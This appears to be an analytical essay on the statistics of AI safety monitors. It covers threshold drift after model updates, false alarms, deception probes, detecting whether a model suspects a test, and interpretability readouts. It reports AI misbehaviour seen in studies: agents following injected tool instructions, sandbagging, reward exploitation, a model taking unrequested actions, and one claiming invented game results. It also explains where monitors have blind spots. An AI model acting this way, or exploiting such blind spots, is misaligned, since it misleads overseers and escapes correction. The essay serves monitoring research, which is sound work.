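A monitor uses a threshold to decide from a score whether a dangerous state is present, which works only if the scores stay on the same scale. AUROC, the usual measure of a monitor's quality, depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when every score shifts by the same amount. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average flags 1% of those prompts. But if a new version of the model raises every score by 1.3 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 15%.

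Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, observed almost exactly this. They set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the underlying models without changing the probes or thresholds. In the first nine of their 18 main tests, the false positive rate at least doubled in eight. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell by at least half in one, which made that monitor more permissive than intended. In the worst test, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 tests.

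Scoring stored harmless prompts with the new model and resetting the threshold brought the average false positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target, without any new labels.

Thresholds can also fail without an update. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an AI agent whose tools sometimes returned text containing malicious instructions. The agent attempted each task ten times, and a probe predicted whether each attempt would follow those instructions. The probe had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to produce false alarms on 5% of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Thresholds meant to produce false alarms on 10% of tasks produced them on 18.7% with this probe and 20.0% with one that also used the visible text. Gao labels the evidence insufficient because the study had fewer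 than the planned minimum of 40 positive tasks, but a good AUROC didn't guarantee a usable alarm here.

A long task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten checks and 64% over twenty. A designer therefore has to set the false positive rate for the whole task rather than for each check.

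Low rates also take many examples to verify. Suppose a designer sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless tasks. To be 95% confident that the true false positive rate is at most α, the designer needs

m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

That requires 59 independent tasks for a rate of 5% and 299 for 1%. On another benchmark, Gao had only 23 tasks, too few to certify even a 10% rate, so the monitor's rule was to raise no alarms.

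### Deception probes

A common way to build a deception probe is to contrast two instructions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. The model receives the same factual sentence after an instruction to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, and logistic regression learns to separate the two sets of activations. The method excludes the last five tokens so that the probe can't rely on whether the sentence turns out to be true.

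A short story fits neither instruction, but the probe still assigns it to one of them. Natarajan and colleagues review earlier research in which these probes sometimes flagged completely honest answers and often flagged fiction and role-play. The probes may be detecting the difference between recalling facts and inventing things.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the facts 2.5%. In the larger Llama 3.3 70B, the wording explained 71.0%. A score labelled "deception" therefore depends heavily on how someone worded the contrasting instructions.

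On one set of lies that models told under pressure, the probe with the standard instructions had an AUROC of 0.374, so it usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about dishonesty under pressure raised this to 0.697. Across ten datasets, the average AUROC was 0.689 with the standard instructions, 0.721 with the best single alternative, and 0.797 with the best alternative for each dataset. The last figure is partly luck, because the researchers chose the best instructions for each dataset using the same data they used to calculate the AUROC.

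### Rare states and many detectors

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor flags 90% of dangerous cases and 1% of harmless ones. A million cases would look like this:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged once | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
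| Flagged again by a second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

Fewer than 1% of the flags are correct, but a flag still raises the probability of danger by a factor of about 89. That justifies a second look, but not the conclusion that the model is deceiving someone.

The last row assumes that the second check has the same error rates as the monitor and that its errors are independent of the monitor's. If the word "toxin" triggers false alarms in both, the second check removes fewer of them. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on attempted misuse and found that their probe correlated less with a separate classifier than two such classifiers did with each other. This is one reason to combine different kinds of monitor.

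The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009% for half the flags to be right without a second check. Verifying that rate would take about 33,000 independent harmless cases by Gao's formula.

Adding detectors makes false alarms more common, just as lengthening a list of concepts does. If each of twenty independent detectors flags 1% of harmless inputs, the chance that at least one does so is

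1 − 0.99^20 = 0.18

Out of a million harmless inputs, about 182,000 would then get at least one flag. To keep that share at 1%, each detector could flag only about 0.05% of harmless inputs. If detectors that each flag 1% tend to make the same mistakes, the combined share is lower than 18.2%, and it stays at 1% if they always err together.

### Does the model suspect a test?

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than in ordinary use, so researchers want to detect this recognition even when the model doesn't voice it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to do this for Claude Opus 4.6 with a natural language autoencoder. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and used the autoencoder to explain the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each explanation showed awareness of being evaluated, and they flagged the transcript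 if at least one did.

The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the explanations may have reflected the topic rather than any suspicion. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never voiced suspicion.

The researchers treat the 4% from ordinary coding as an approximate noise floor. But that 4% is 2 out of 50, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so a result only slightly above 5% isn't strong evidence of suspicion.

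The measure is also sensitive to rare errors. If errors are independent, one false positive in about 1,200 explanations is enough to flag 4% of transcripts. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations, but a false positive rate of 3% per explanation would flag 78% of transcripts that contain no suspicion. The judge must therefore be far more reliable than that on ordinary coding, though it may be less reliable on some benchmarks. For example, the researchers counted an explanation that a text was "consistent with swebench task format" as awareness, though it could be only a description of the text.

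Sampling can also miss real suspicion. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the measured rate of suspicion was lower than the rate at which the model openly voiced it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the suspicion took up only a small part of them. If it occupied 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 tokens would include any of those 20 only about 22% of the time.

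Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the rate as a relative metric, for comparing evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks there is a 20% chance of a test. In their own comparisons, the rate moved in the expected direction. Pushing the activations towards evaluation awareness raised it on all six evaluations, and pushing them away lowered it. Making the prompts of eleven evaluations more realistic either lowered the rate or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were within the noise.

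These comparisons use the same instrument, so a constant error cancels, as it does when researchers compare logit differences on two prompts. Comparing two evaluations is less reliable, because one may contain more text that looks like an exam and so produce more false positives.

### "Manipulation" in a readout

Safety auditors using the Jacobian lens look for revealing words in its ranked list. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic" can appear there during safety tests even when the model's output doesn't express these ideas. The paper treats "fake" and "fictional" as signs that the model recognizes a test.

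"Manipulation" could reflect a plan to manipulate someone, the subject of the conversation, or a judgment that someone else is being manipulative. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder explained one of Claude Opus 4.6's activations as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The model didn't blackmail anyone in that transcript, but an auditor who saw only the word "manipulation" might have concluded that it was planning to manipulate someone.

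"Fictional" is ambiguous too, because it also appears when the model plays a character other than Claude. To interpret such a word, an auditor needs to know how often it appears in similar harmless conversations. Suppose "manipulation" reaches the top ten in 60% of blackmail tests and in 40% of harmless conversations about office politics. Finding it then multiplies the odds that the conversation is a blackmail test rather than a harmless one by only 1.5, and it is even weaker evidence of whether the model plans to manipulate anyone.

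The paper also applied the lens to models trained to misbehave. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in a model trained to exploit flaws in its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" appeared in one trained to write malicious code. These results show that the lens can display words related to a known bad intention. They are less informative about audits of unknown models, because someone who already knows the answer can more easily spot the relevant words in a long list.

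Interventions provide stronger evidence. When the researchers removed the representations behind words such as "fake" and "fictional", models sometimes showed malicious behaviour that they had not shown before, which suggests the representations had affected the behaviour. Removing unrelated directions of equal size is a useful control, since any damage to the activations might change what a model does.

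### A dangerous state with no detector

Low scores from twenty yes-or-no detectors provide little evidence about a dangerous state that isn't on their list. In the earlier example, passing a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous cases lowers the probability of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 99,000. But if half the dangerous cases involve an unlisted state, which the monitor flags no more often than harmless text, passing lowers the probability only to about 1 in 18,000.

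A detector can also miss a state that is on the list if the state takes an unfamiliar form. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe for Llama 3.1 8B on role-playing scenarios. The probe had an AUROC of 0.706 on reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). A probe trained on examples of sandbagging reached 0.869 using only directions found in the role-playing data. The activations therefore contained useful information that the original probe's direction did not capture.

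Yoo and Skapars partly fixed this by asking a language model which of those directions seemed likely to apply beyond role-play. Retraining the probe on the selected directions raised its AUROC to 0.881 on insider trading, but only to 0.662 on sandbagging.

Finding no failures in a sample has a similar limit. Anthropic's system card describes an audit in which a language model read 500 transcripts from tests of chemical and biological abilities and found no signs of sandbagging. This suggests a true rate below about 0.6%, assuming that the language model would recognize sandbagging. A behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 transcripts has a 95% chance of not appearing in a random sample of 500. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says more generally that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

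Free-text readouts can suggest states that nobody thought to list. Anthropic's system card describes an AI investigator that used an autoencoder to look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In one group, the model took important actions that the user hadn't requested, while apparently representing the user as having approved them. A designer could turn that description into a new yes-or-no detector and test it on fresh examples. But the investigator worked on transcripts that other monitors had flagged as concerning, so a state with no visible effects could easily be missing from them.

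### Combining the checks

A monitor can use both kinds of evidence, but it should start with the absolute kind, checking whether each detector's score is high enough, and then rank only the detectors that pass. In the following example, each score is the number of standard deviations above that detector's average on harmless text, and every threshold is 3.3. If scores on harmless text follow a bell curve, each detector would flag about 0.05% of harmless texts, and twenty independent detectors would together flag about 1%.

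| Transcript | Deception | Sabotage | Flattery | Unfamiliarity | Ranking alone | Threshold, then ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine coding | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 | Deception | No flag |
| Invented test results | 5.1 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 | Deception | Deception, then flattery |
| Text unlike the training data | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 6.0 | Deception | Unfamiliar |

The ranking gives the same result for all three transcripts, although only one of them contains evidence of deception. It becomes useful once the threshold has shown that there is something to explain. However, a monitor using this threshold would miss a real but weak case of deception with a score of 3.0.

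The "unfamiliarity" score measures how far an activation lies from those in the training data, as the earlier distance and residual detectors do. It needs its own alarm because the other scores, high or low, are unreliable on unfamiliar input. A new language or document format may set off this alarm without being dangerous. The alarm also misses dangerous states that resemble familiar ones, much as the distance detectors accepted most birds of unseen species. Designers would have to reset its threshold after each model update, as with the detectors.

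A flag that passes these checks still needs confirmation that doesn't rely on the same score, which the transcript sometimes provides. In an example from Anthropic's system card, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and reported that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. It had no tool for running code, so the transcript is enough to show that the claim was false. According to the autoencoder's explanation, the model also represented the results as invented, which is harder to confirm.

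Causal tests can correct a misleading label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and the autoencoder's explanation at that token referred to deception. A monitor that looked for this word would have raised a flag. But the explanations of earlier tokens showed no plan to deceive. When the researchers traced which features had influenced the answer, they found that the model had worked out 491 before it used the calculator, and that this result affected its answer more strongly than the calculator's output did.
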